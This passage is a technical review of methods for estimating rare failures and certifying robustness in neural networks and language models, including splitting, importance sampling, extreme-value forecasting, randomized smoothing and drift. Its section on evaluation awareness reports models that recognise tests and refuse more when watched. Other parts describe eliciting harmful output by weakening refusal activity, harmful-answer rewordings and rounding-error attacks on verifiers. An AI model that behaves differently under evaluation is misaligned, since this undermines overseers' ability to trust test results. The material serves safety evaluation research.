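Researchers have developed ways to measure rarer failures without running millions of plain tests. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which physicists developed around 1950. It requires a score $s$ that shows how close the model is to failing. For an image classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one, so the model fails when $s\ge0$. The method places a series of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ on the way to failure and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

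$$P(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}),\qquad L_0=-\infty.$$

With Webb and colleagues' usual settings, the program works as follows:

1. It draws 10,000 random inputs, such as noisy versions of a photograph, and calculates their scores.
2. It sets the next level so that 10% of the inputs reach it, and discards the others.
3. It copies the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
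4. It changes each copy in up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the score below the level. The copies spread out but stay at least as close to failure.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until at least 10% of the inputs fail, and multiplies all the shares together.

If each of six rounds keeps 10% of the inputs, and 40% of the inputs fail after the last round, the estimated failure rate is $0.1^6\times0.4$, or four in ten million. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires one more round, which is about ten million runs of the model. Plain sampling would need ten times as many inputs for each such drop.

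If the model couldn't fail, the program would never finish, so Webb and colleagues stop it when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. This is a statistical conclusion and doesn't prove that the model can't fail.

Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties that the network should satisfy and had proved which ones it could violate. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs per property found no violation for eight of the 172 properties that could be violated. By the rule of three, ten billion tests without a failure only limit the failure rate to three in ten billion. Splitting found violations of all 172 and reported a failure rate of zero for the other 328. A typical run took three seconds, while plain sampling took three minutes.

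When failures were common enough to check with plain sampling, the estimates agreed closely with it. In theory, they are correct on average if the scores vary continuously and each round starts from perfectly random inputs above the current level. In practice, many inputs descend from the same survivors, which introduces error that more random steps reduce. Repeating the procedure shows how much the estimates vary, but not whether every run misses the same failures. Every run could miss a failure if the scores of the inputs around it don't indicate that it is close.

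Webb and colleagues caution that the method may not suit deliberate attacks. It measures how common failures are among random inputs, but an attacker needs to find only one failure. Even if only one random perturbation in $10^{20}$ fools a classifier, an attack that follows the gradient may quickly find one that does.

Text is harder to change in small steps than an image, so Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, change the numbers inside the network instead. They estimated how likely small language models were to choose a particular next token (a word or part of one), for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method uses a fitted approximation of the distribution of these internal numbers, so errors in the approximation carry over to the estimate. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when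 they penalised underestimates heavily.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split unfinished responses into copies instead. They generate many responses at once, each with a weight, and pause at intervals to group them by signals inside the model that help predict a harmful ending. They make more copies of the responses in a rare group, and the copies share the group's total weight. If a group has two responses with weights of 0.005 each and the program replaces them with 20 copies, each copy gets 0.0005. The estimated probability of a harmful response is the total weight of all harmful responses at the end. This estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes individual estimates less precise.

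### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeated 313 plainly harmful requests 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When 10,000 responses to each request were randomly sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these answers may have been wrongly judged harmful, since a judge that wrongly flags an average of one response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to about 63% of requests.

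To estimate such small probabilities with fewer responses, they use importance sampling. They make the model less safe by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, collect responses from this altered version, and correct for the change. If $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of response $x_i$ under the original and altered models, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ responses is

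$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose 40 of 100 responses from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated probability of a harmful response from the original is then $0.4\times0.001$, or 0.04%.

The altered model has to stay fairly close to the original. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses, but the original might almost never write them, so a few responses with large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models' predictions and by having the original finish responses that the altered model began. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

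The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer responses. This comparison is weak for the rarest failures, because even 10,000 plain samples contain only one harmful response on average when the probability is one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which plain sampling had found no harmful response. Some of their estimates are far smaller than one in 10,000, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ that no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm. The method also needs access to the model's internal values, which for closed models usually only the developers have.

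Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model rewrite 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million, but 28% for one rewording. They confirmed the general effect by sampling 100 responses to each of 100 requests. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings. A very low probability of a harmful answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to other wordings.

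They also used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. Predicting risk in a deployment thousands of times larger than the test requires extrapolating much further.

### Forecasting from the ten highest scores

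In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They can measure this even if no sampled response has shown the behaviour, because they can compute the probability the model assigns to a given text.

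They convert each probability $p$ to a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which

$$\ln(1/n)\approx a\psi_n+b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger $n$. In this invented example, the test has 1,000 queries and the last two rows are forecasts:

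| Share of queries with a higher score | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

If the score rose by 0.4 or 0.6 per row after the second row, instead of 0.5, the last forecast would be 13% or 26%.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save computation, they measured how likely each query was to elicit one fixed harmful sentence for its topic. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions.

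The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the rest must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of about 140 to about 19. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method, so their errors were more often on the cautious side.

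Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a high probability were better, off by a factor of six or seven on average. These forecasts used the probability that the model would produce a key word after it had already begun the harmful sentence.

Angell and colleagues criticise the use of a fixed sentence as a substitute for harmfulness, since a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues addressed this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling full responses and checking whether the key word appeared anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not be exceeded. Jones and colleagues also predicted 75% of the cases in which the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set. The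 error is smaller partly because the probabilities are larger, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

### Will the tail continue the same way?

Extrapolation assumes that the most dangerous queries in a deployment follow the same pattern as the ten most dangerous in the test. Suppose one user in a million adds an unusual string of characters that disables the model's refusals. A test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly contain no such string, so the ten highest scores will not reflect this risk.

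Jones and colleagues reply that extreme value theory holds under fairly general conditions and that the forecasts often worked in practice. They concede that ten scores are sensitive to chance and that a test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They suggest checking which of the three patterns fits best and adding uncertainty estimates, but did neither. They say forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But the largest gap they tested was a factor of about 1,000, and going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

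An earlier use of the theory is a reason for caution. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used it to estimate a perturbation size below which an image classifier would be safe. Webb and colleagues report that the estimate was often wrong, because it was larger than a perturbation already known to fool the classifier. The later forecasts extrapolate a different quantity, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows that a general theorem about maxima doesn't guarantee a correct estimate from a limited sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study of rare events in language models as "still in its infancy".

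The forecasts also assume that deployment queries resemble test queries. Kaur compared two safety test suites with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the suites resemble actual attacks. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts on a different kind of query, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They hope past usage or a small trial release will provide representative queries for many risks. They also propose using real queries to update the forecasts during deployment and checking whether the highest scores still follow the line.

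## How sure are formal and statistical guarantees?

Attacks and random tests can reveal failures, but they can't show that there are no others. Three kinds of guarantee go further. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog". A proof lets a tester state that no change within a given size alters this label. A guarantee based on sampling lets the tester state the same thing, but the procedure has a known chance of being wrong, such as 0.1%. An estimate of the share of harmful changes lets the tester state only that, for example, 99.98% of random changes leave the label the same. That may be good enough for accidental changes, such as those caused by a scratched camera lens, but an attacker will look for the 0.02% of changes that do alter the label.

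### Proving that no perturbation works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove robustness. Many networks consist of simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. For any fixed set of active units, the network is a linear formula. A verifier can therefore work through the possible sets and find the permitted perturbation that brings the network closest to changing its answer:

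$$L^*=\min_{\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big(f_t(x)-\max_{i\neq t}f_i(x)\Big).$$

Here $x_0$ is the original picture, $t$ is its label, $f_i$ is the network's score for category $i$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. If $L^*$ is positive, no permitted perturbation changes the label. If it is negative, the verifier has found an adversarial example. A verifier is called complete if it always reaches one of these two answers, given enough time.

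The time a complete verifier needs can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted that nobody had shown a complete method to work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Incomplete verifiers are faster. Layer by layer, they calculate a range sure to contain every value each unit can take, then check whether the original label wins even in the worst combination. Because these ranges are wider than necessary, an incomplete verifier may fail to certify a picture on which the network is robust.

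Certified robustness, the share of test inputs with a guarantee, is a lower bound on a model's true robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Each proof covers only one picture and one type of change. For example, a proof that a photo of a dog keeps its label when no pixel changes by more than 2 brightness levels doesn't cover fog, a rotated camera or another photo of the same dog. A proof also doesn't show that the label is correct, so researchers often count only the guaranteed pictures that the network labels correctly.

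### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives up certainty but works with networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues build a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, around an existing network. It adds random noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. To certify a picture, they proceed as follows:

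1. They run the network on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, say "dog".
2. They run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for "dog". If they reused the first 100 copies, the choice of label would bias the count.
3. They calculate a lower confidence limit $p$ (a one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit) for the share of all possible noisy copies that the network would label "dog". The limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
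4. If $p$ is above one half, they certify the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Otherwise they certify nothing.

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share $p$ of the area under the curve to its left. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and 99,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "dog". The lower limit is then about 98.9%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.57. The radius limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. An attacker could reach this limit by changing 100 values by about 15 brightness levels each, or 1,000 values by between 4 and 5.

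The formula comes from a worst-case argument. By altering the picture, an attacker moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The tester doesn't know which copies the network labels "dog", only that they make up at least a share $p$ of the original cloud. In the worst case, the attacker moves the cloud straight towards the copies with other labels. After a move of length $d$, the share of votes for "dog" is still at least

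$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-d/\sigma\big),$$

which is above one half as long as $d$ is smaller than $R$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from this vote share alone.

The number of votes limits the radius, even if the network would label every possible noisy copy "dog". After $n$ unanimous votes with an error allowance of $\alpha$, the lower limit is $p=\alpha^{1/n}$. For an allowance of 0.1%, the radius is at most 2.5σ with 1,000 votes, 3.8σ with 100,000, and 4.3σ with a million. More noise increases the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, with a classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered photographs. For a radius of 3, they used more noise and certified 12%, with a classifier that was right on 44% of unaltered photographs.

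Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, so the 49% comes from a sample of 500. Sampling error gives that figure a range of about 45% to 53%. The 0.1% allowance matters much less, because it would lead to at most half a false certificate on average among 500 photographs.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a developer who certifies it and then deploys the original network has no guarantee. The smoothed classifier must take a vote for every prediction, and to keep its error rate at 0.1%, it abstains when the vote is too close. It abstained on 12% of photographs with 100 votes each, and on 1% with 10,000 votes each. An attacker can also force it to abstain by altering a picture until the vote is nearly tied, even within the certified radius.

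### Certifying with fewer votes

Many of the 100,000 votes are unnecessary if the tester only wants to know whether a picture is robust at one chosen radius. With $\sigma=1$, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share above 69%, and 19 unanimous votes can show this with a 0.1% error allowance. But a tester who checks after 19 votes and continues if the result is unclear can't keep using the ordinary interval, because each check adds another chance of error.

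*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) solves this with confidence sequences, which provide a new interval after every vote. With a stated probability, all the intervals contain the true share, so the tester can stop as soon as the answer is clear. On CIFAR-10 pictures, this method needed an average of 531 votes to decide whether a radius of 0.5 held, compared with 1,976 for an earlier adaptive method. For a radius of 2, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. Pictures close to the threshold still need many votes, and so does certifying the largest possible radius.

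Voráček also narrows the interval for a fixed number of votes. The Clopper–Pearson interval is usually wider than necessary because votes come in whole numbers. Voráček removes the excess by using a random number $w$ between 0 and 1 in the calculation. After $n$ unanimous votes, the lower limit rises from $\alpha^{1/n}$ to $(\alpha/w)^{1/n}$. With 100,000 votes and $w=0.5$, the radius grows only from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The same votes can give different radii, so a developer who repeated the calculation until $w$ happened to be small would lose the guarantee.

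### RoMA and the share of harmful perturbations

Aviation regulators don't require proof that an engine can never fail, but they do limit how often it may. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, apply this approach to neural networks. They estimate the probability that a random perturbation of limited size makes a classifier choose a wrong label with a confidence above some threshold, usually 60%. They ignore wrong labels with lower confidence because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator in such cases. For each picture, the method works as follows:

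1. It creates 1,000 random perturbations and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label in each.
2. It tests whether these scores follow a bell curve.
3. If they don't, it replaces each score $x$ with $(x^\lambda-1)/\lambda$ for a suitable number $\lambda$ and tests again. If the second test also fails, it returns no result.
4. It calculates the mean and standard deviation and uses the bell curve to work out how often a score would exceed the threshold.

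In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 96% of perturbations score below it and count as harmless.

The bell curve lets a tester estimate failure rates far below one in 1,000, but only if the scores continue to follow it beyond the observed range. Suppose the failure threshold is 5 standard deviations above the mean, so the bell curve predicts one failure in 3.5 million. If a separate fault causes failure on one perturbation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. The scores could then pass the test for a bell curve, and the estimated failure rate would be about 350 times too low. Multi-level splitting avoids this assumption by sampling progressively closer to failure.

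Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the possible inputs into regions that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On six small artificial networks, RoMA's results were within 1 percentage point of the exact ones. RoMA took about 8 minutes per network, and Exact Count took between 4 minutes and an hour. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, so the researchers had no exact values to check RoMA's scores of 97% to 99% against.

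The agreement is weak evidence about rare failures, because the six networks failed on between 10.6% and 95.4% of inputs. A tester can measure failure rates this high by counting failures in a random sample, and 10,000 inputs give a margin of error of at most about 1 percentage point. An error that large would make an estimate useless if the true failure rate were one in a million.

Simple counting also worked well in this range for text. Levy and colleagues replaced single letters in sentences and measured how often a language model still classified the sentences correctly. The scores did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation, but a sample of 500 sentences gave a robustness of 94.4%, close to the 94.6% they found by trying every replacement in all 1,821 sentences.

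RoMA can also fail to return a result. In Levy and Katz's experiments with CIFAR-10 pictures, it failed on 18% of queries in one experiment and about 10% in another. If the network is unusually fragile on those pictures, the average over the others will overstate its robustness.

### Inputs that nobody has tested

The guarantees so far apply to individual inputs, but a deployed model will receive new ones. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, treat the verified pictures as a sample. They find the largest perturbation each picture can withstand, then estimate, with a confidence interval, the size that all but 5% of correctly labelled pictures can withstand. When they compared three handwritten-digit networks in pairs, they needed at least 200 verified pictures to tell reliably which was more robust. About 100 were enough if they assumed perturbation sizes followed a log-normal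 distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, proposed a guarantee for untested inputs. They draw a large random sample of inputs and record two numbers for each: the network's confidence in its label, and the distance to the nearest input with a different label. For any confidence level $\kappa$, the guaranteed radius $\rho$ is the smallest distance among the sampled inputs with at least that confidence. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of sample,

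$$\Pr(\text{distance}<\rho\mid\text{confidence}\ge\kappa)<\epsilon/p_{\min}$$

for all confidence levels that at least a share $p_{\min}$ of inputs reach. Here $\epsilon$ is a probability that the tester chooses, not the size of a perturbation.

With $\epsilon=0.0025$, $p_{\min}=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, at most 5% of confident inputs fall short of the guaranteed radius, and the sample must contain 31,635 inputs. Reducing the limit to 1%, with $\epsilon=0.0001$ and $p_{\min}=0.01$, requires 989,534 inputs. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or the pictures. If the tester had fixed a single radius and confidence level in advance, roughly 1,800 inputs without a counterexample would have been enough for the 5% limit. The larger sample is needed because the guarantee covers all combinations of radius and confidence level at once.

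This "global" guarantee still allows some inputs to be fragile, and it requires a random sample from the data the model will receive. Blohm and colleagues did not have a million new photographs, so they added noise to existing ones. They then checked the guarantee on separate test pictures in 230 runs with 40 networks, and 19 runs (8%) appeared to violate it, although $\delta$ allows only 1%. Fourteen of the 19 came from two of the ten groups of runs, and they suspect that the noisy pictures represented the real data poorly in those groups. Without those two groups the rate is 2.8%, but this figure is too favourable because it leaves out groups for having many violations.

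They also calculated how the guarantee weakens when the sample comes from the wrong distribution. If the two distributions differ by at most $\Lambda$ in the probability they give to any set of inputs, the limit becomes

$$\frac{\epsilon+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

With the settings for the 5% limit, a difference of one percentage point raises the limit to 31%. For photographs, it is hard to know whether the difference is that small.

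The result also depends on how the tester measures the distance to the nearest counterexample. Blohm and colleagues used the gradient attack PGD in 150 of the runs. PGD can miss closer counterexamples, so the guarantee for those runs covers only counterexamples that PGD would find. They used a verifier in the other 80 runs, all on networks for handwritten digits.

### Ten seeds

Two networks that differ only in the random numbers used in training can have very different certified robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They checked 100 test images per network with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2025, and allowed five minutes per image.

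The table shows the average share of certified images, its standard deviation across the ten seeds, and the correlation between the networks' results on the first 50 images and on the other 50:

| Images | Perturbation size | Average certified | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
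| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on the Mars images. These deviations are small partly because Le and Cao stopped each training run when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

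The large spread on MNIST also reflects how quickly certified robustness falls as the perturbation grows. The average drops by 59 points between sizes 0.006 and 0.008, so a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the perturbation a network can withstand. Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, since an image it can't certify within five minutes isn't necessarily vulnerable.

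Le and Cao then looked at eleven papers on improving certified robustness. None reported confidence intervals, and their largest improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. All are smaller than the highest standard deviations in the table, and Le and Cao conclude that the improvements are probably unconvincing.

The experiment is too small and too different from those papers to establish this. Le and Cao used one four-layer design, shrank the Mars images to 28 by 28 grey pixels, and trained the networks without any method for increasing robustness. In an earlier study, a small MNIST network trained on attacked pictures was provably robust on 94.6% of test pictures at a perturbation size of 0.1, more than ten times the size in Le and Cao's experiment. Networks like that may vary less from seed to seed. On the Mars images, the 11.8-point figure is also the highest of six, and the other five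 are between 4.9 and 6.3 points, below several of the published improvements.

However, even a standard deviation of 6 points would be a problem for papers that train each network once, because the results of two equally good training methods would differ by about 7 points on average by chance. The eleven papers may well describe real improvements, but readers can't tell which improvements are real without repeated training runs.

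Because a certificate applies to one trained network, a developer could train ten and deploy the best. Le and Cao object that this tunes the random seed on the test data, and that a lucky network may not keep its advantage on new images. On MNIST, the networks that did best on one half of the images also did best on the other. The correlation between halves was weaker on the Mars images, at 0.31, but with only ten networks, its 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8. Fifty images may also be too few to show small differences between networks.

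If a developer trains ten networks from different random seeds and keeps the one with the largest share of certified test images, its certificates are still valid for that network and those images. But the share is probably higher than it would be on new images, so the developer should measure it again on new ones. A developer who retrains the network also needs new certificates.

### Rounding errors

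Proofs usually treat a network as an exact mathematical formula, but computers round the result of almost every calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They gradually darkened a picture until a complete verifier could barely certify it, then used the verifier to find the perturbation that came closest to changing the label. Finally, they made random changes of less than a millionth to the pixel values until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

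They tried this on 32 pictures from each of two datasets, with five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. On CIFAR-10, the number of successes ranged from 6 of 32 pictures with one graphics-chip method to 25 with a faster but less precise one. A certificate can therefore hold for one implementation of a network and fail for another.

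Jia and Rinard got the 26% success rate on pictures they created at the edge of what the verifier could certify, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary pictures. An incomplete verifier certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures, but its wider ranges left a safety margin, so it certified none of the darkened versions. But when Jia and Rinard designed a network to exploit rounding, they fooled this verifier too. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

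Rounding also causes errors without an attacker. Le and Cao cite a 2025 benchmark that Manino and colleagues designed to expose rounding problems, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. They also report that in the 2025 verification competition, the same check could give different results on different hardware.

As a simple precaution, developers can verify a slightly larger perturbation than necessary, but Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because the numerical error has no known limit. A verifier can instead round every calculation in the cautious direction, but its results are valid only for the implementations it takes into account. Developers can also restrict the network to coarse, evenly spaced values, so that the verifier and the deployed network calculate exactly the same result. Researchers had studied robust training for such networks much less than for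 ordinary ones.

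## Why can a robustness result stop being true after deployment?

Proofs and test scores remain correct for the network and inputs they cover, but developers use them to predict how a system will behave after deployment. That prediction can be wrong from the start because the test was unlike real use. It can also become wrong later because of robustness drift, a change over time in a deployed system's robustness, which can come from new inputs, new attacks or changes to the system.

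### The same test, made twice

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) showed that even a careful copy of a test can give a different result. The researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Existing classifiers' accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, although the task was the same and nobody had tried to make the new pictures difficult.

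Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder, and that scores depend heavily on small details of how people select and clean the images. If accuracy had fallen because years of comparing models on the old pictures had favored models that happened to suit those pictures, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with more than one extra point on the new one.

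### Models that recognise a test

A language model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in real use, even if the requests are identical. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference by showing them 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asking whether each was a test. The metric, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest model had the highest score.

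The researchers asked models for this ability directly, so the scores don't show whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or acts on the thought. The scores are also biased, because which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. Every model rated conversations with one Claude model as the most like real use.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, gave four open models 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, with or without a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. The note raised the refusal rate by 13.8 percentage points on average, and by 10.6 points in English. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 3.9 points.

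A shift of this size would matter more than sampling error. If a model gave harmful answers to 5% of 1,000 test requests, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.4 percentage points either way. If the model refused such requests 13.8 points less often in use, it would give harmful answers to nearly 19% of them.

But the note in this experiment told the models they were being tested, so they didn't have to recognise it themselves, and they may have read the note as an instruction to be careful. Two subtler notes reduce this problem. Both stated that someone was logging the responses, and one added that a safety team would review them. That addition raised refusals by 4.6 points. An unannounced test might have an even smaller effect. Garg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

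The direction of the effect can vary too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examined the written reasoning of the model Qwen3-32B. The model tended to comply when its reasoning mentioned a possible test of whether it could follow instructions, and to refuse when its reasoning mentioned a possible safety test. This is only a correlation. A request that looks dangerous could cause both the mention of a safety test and the refusal.

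Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of each of six open models' outputs showed no sign of this, but Li and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Testers can make their prompts more like real ones, but nobody has a reliable way to calculate how much recognition has changed a particular score.

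### Three ways for inputs to change

Even a test that matched real use on the first day can become outdated. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of shift, using $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the right answer. The radiology review *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives an example of each from hospitals:

- In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, but the right answer for a given input does not. For example, the average age of the patients rises.
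- In label shift, the distribution of right answers $P(Y)$ changes. An epidemic makes a disease more common.
- In concept drift, the relationship $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. A hospital revises its rules for which features of a scan count as signs of a disease, so the same scan needs a different answer.

Their effects differ. A model's accuracy is

$$A=\sum_x P(x)\,a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the probability that its answer to input $x$ is right. Covariate shift changes only the weights $P(x)$, as in the speech-recognition example, where accuracy rose or fell with the share of male speakers. Concept drift changes $a(x)$ itself, so even a model that was always right can start to make mistakes on familiar inputs.

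Label shift can change a score even if the model handles each category as well as before. Suppose a detector finds 80% of faulty programs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 10% of programs are faulty, 64% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% are faulty, just 14% of its alarms are correct. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults found, falls from 0.71 to 0.24.

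An actual bug detector lost even more. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, trained it on software vulnerabilities from 2012 to 2014. Its F1 score was above 0.8 on other code from those years but below 0.3 on code from 2015 to 2023. They illustrate one reason with two examples of the same error, releasing a piece of memory twice. In the 2012 example, the two releases are a few lines apart. In the 2023 example, parts of the program that run at the same time can each release the memory. Bugs looked different, although what counts as a bug had not changed. F1 also depends on how common bugs are, so the fall in F1 alone doesn't show how much of the loss came from their new appearance.

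### A century of school portraits

Some kinds of model lose accuracy faster than others. Holzinger and Colletti (*Drift Happens*, 2026) compared many designs on three collections of dated material: American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews, and scientific papers. They trained each model on all data up to a cutoff date, tested it on every period, and repeated this with later cutoffs. They measured decay as the average score on the latest training period minus the average score on all later periods.

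For the portraits, the models had to tell male from female students. Convolutional networks, which detect small patterns anywhere in a picture, were the most accurate at first, at nearly 93%, but their accuracy also fell the most, by almost 14 points. A small, simple network that treats the picture as a list of pixel values lost only 7 points. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the details that best separate the students in one period, such as hairstyles, also change with fashion.

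They conclude that the model with the best test score is often the least robust after deployment. This is true if robustness means a small drop in performance, but the convolutional networks still averaged 79% accuracy on later portraits, compared with 62% for the small network. On the Amazon reviews, the models with the largest drop had slightly lower average errors on future reviews than the simplest trained models, although this order reversed for reviews far enough in the future. The model that decays faster might therefore suit a developer who can retrain every year, but not one who can't retrain for a decade.

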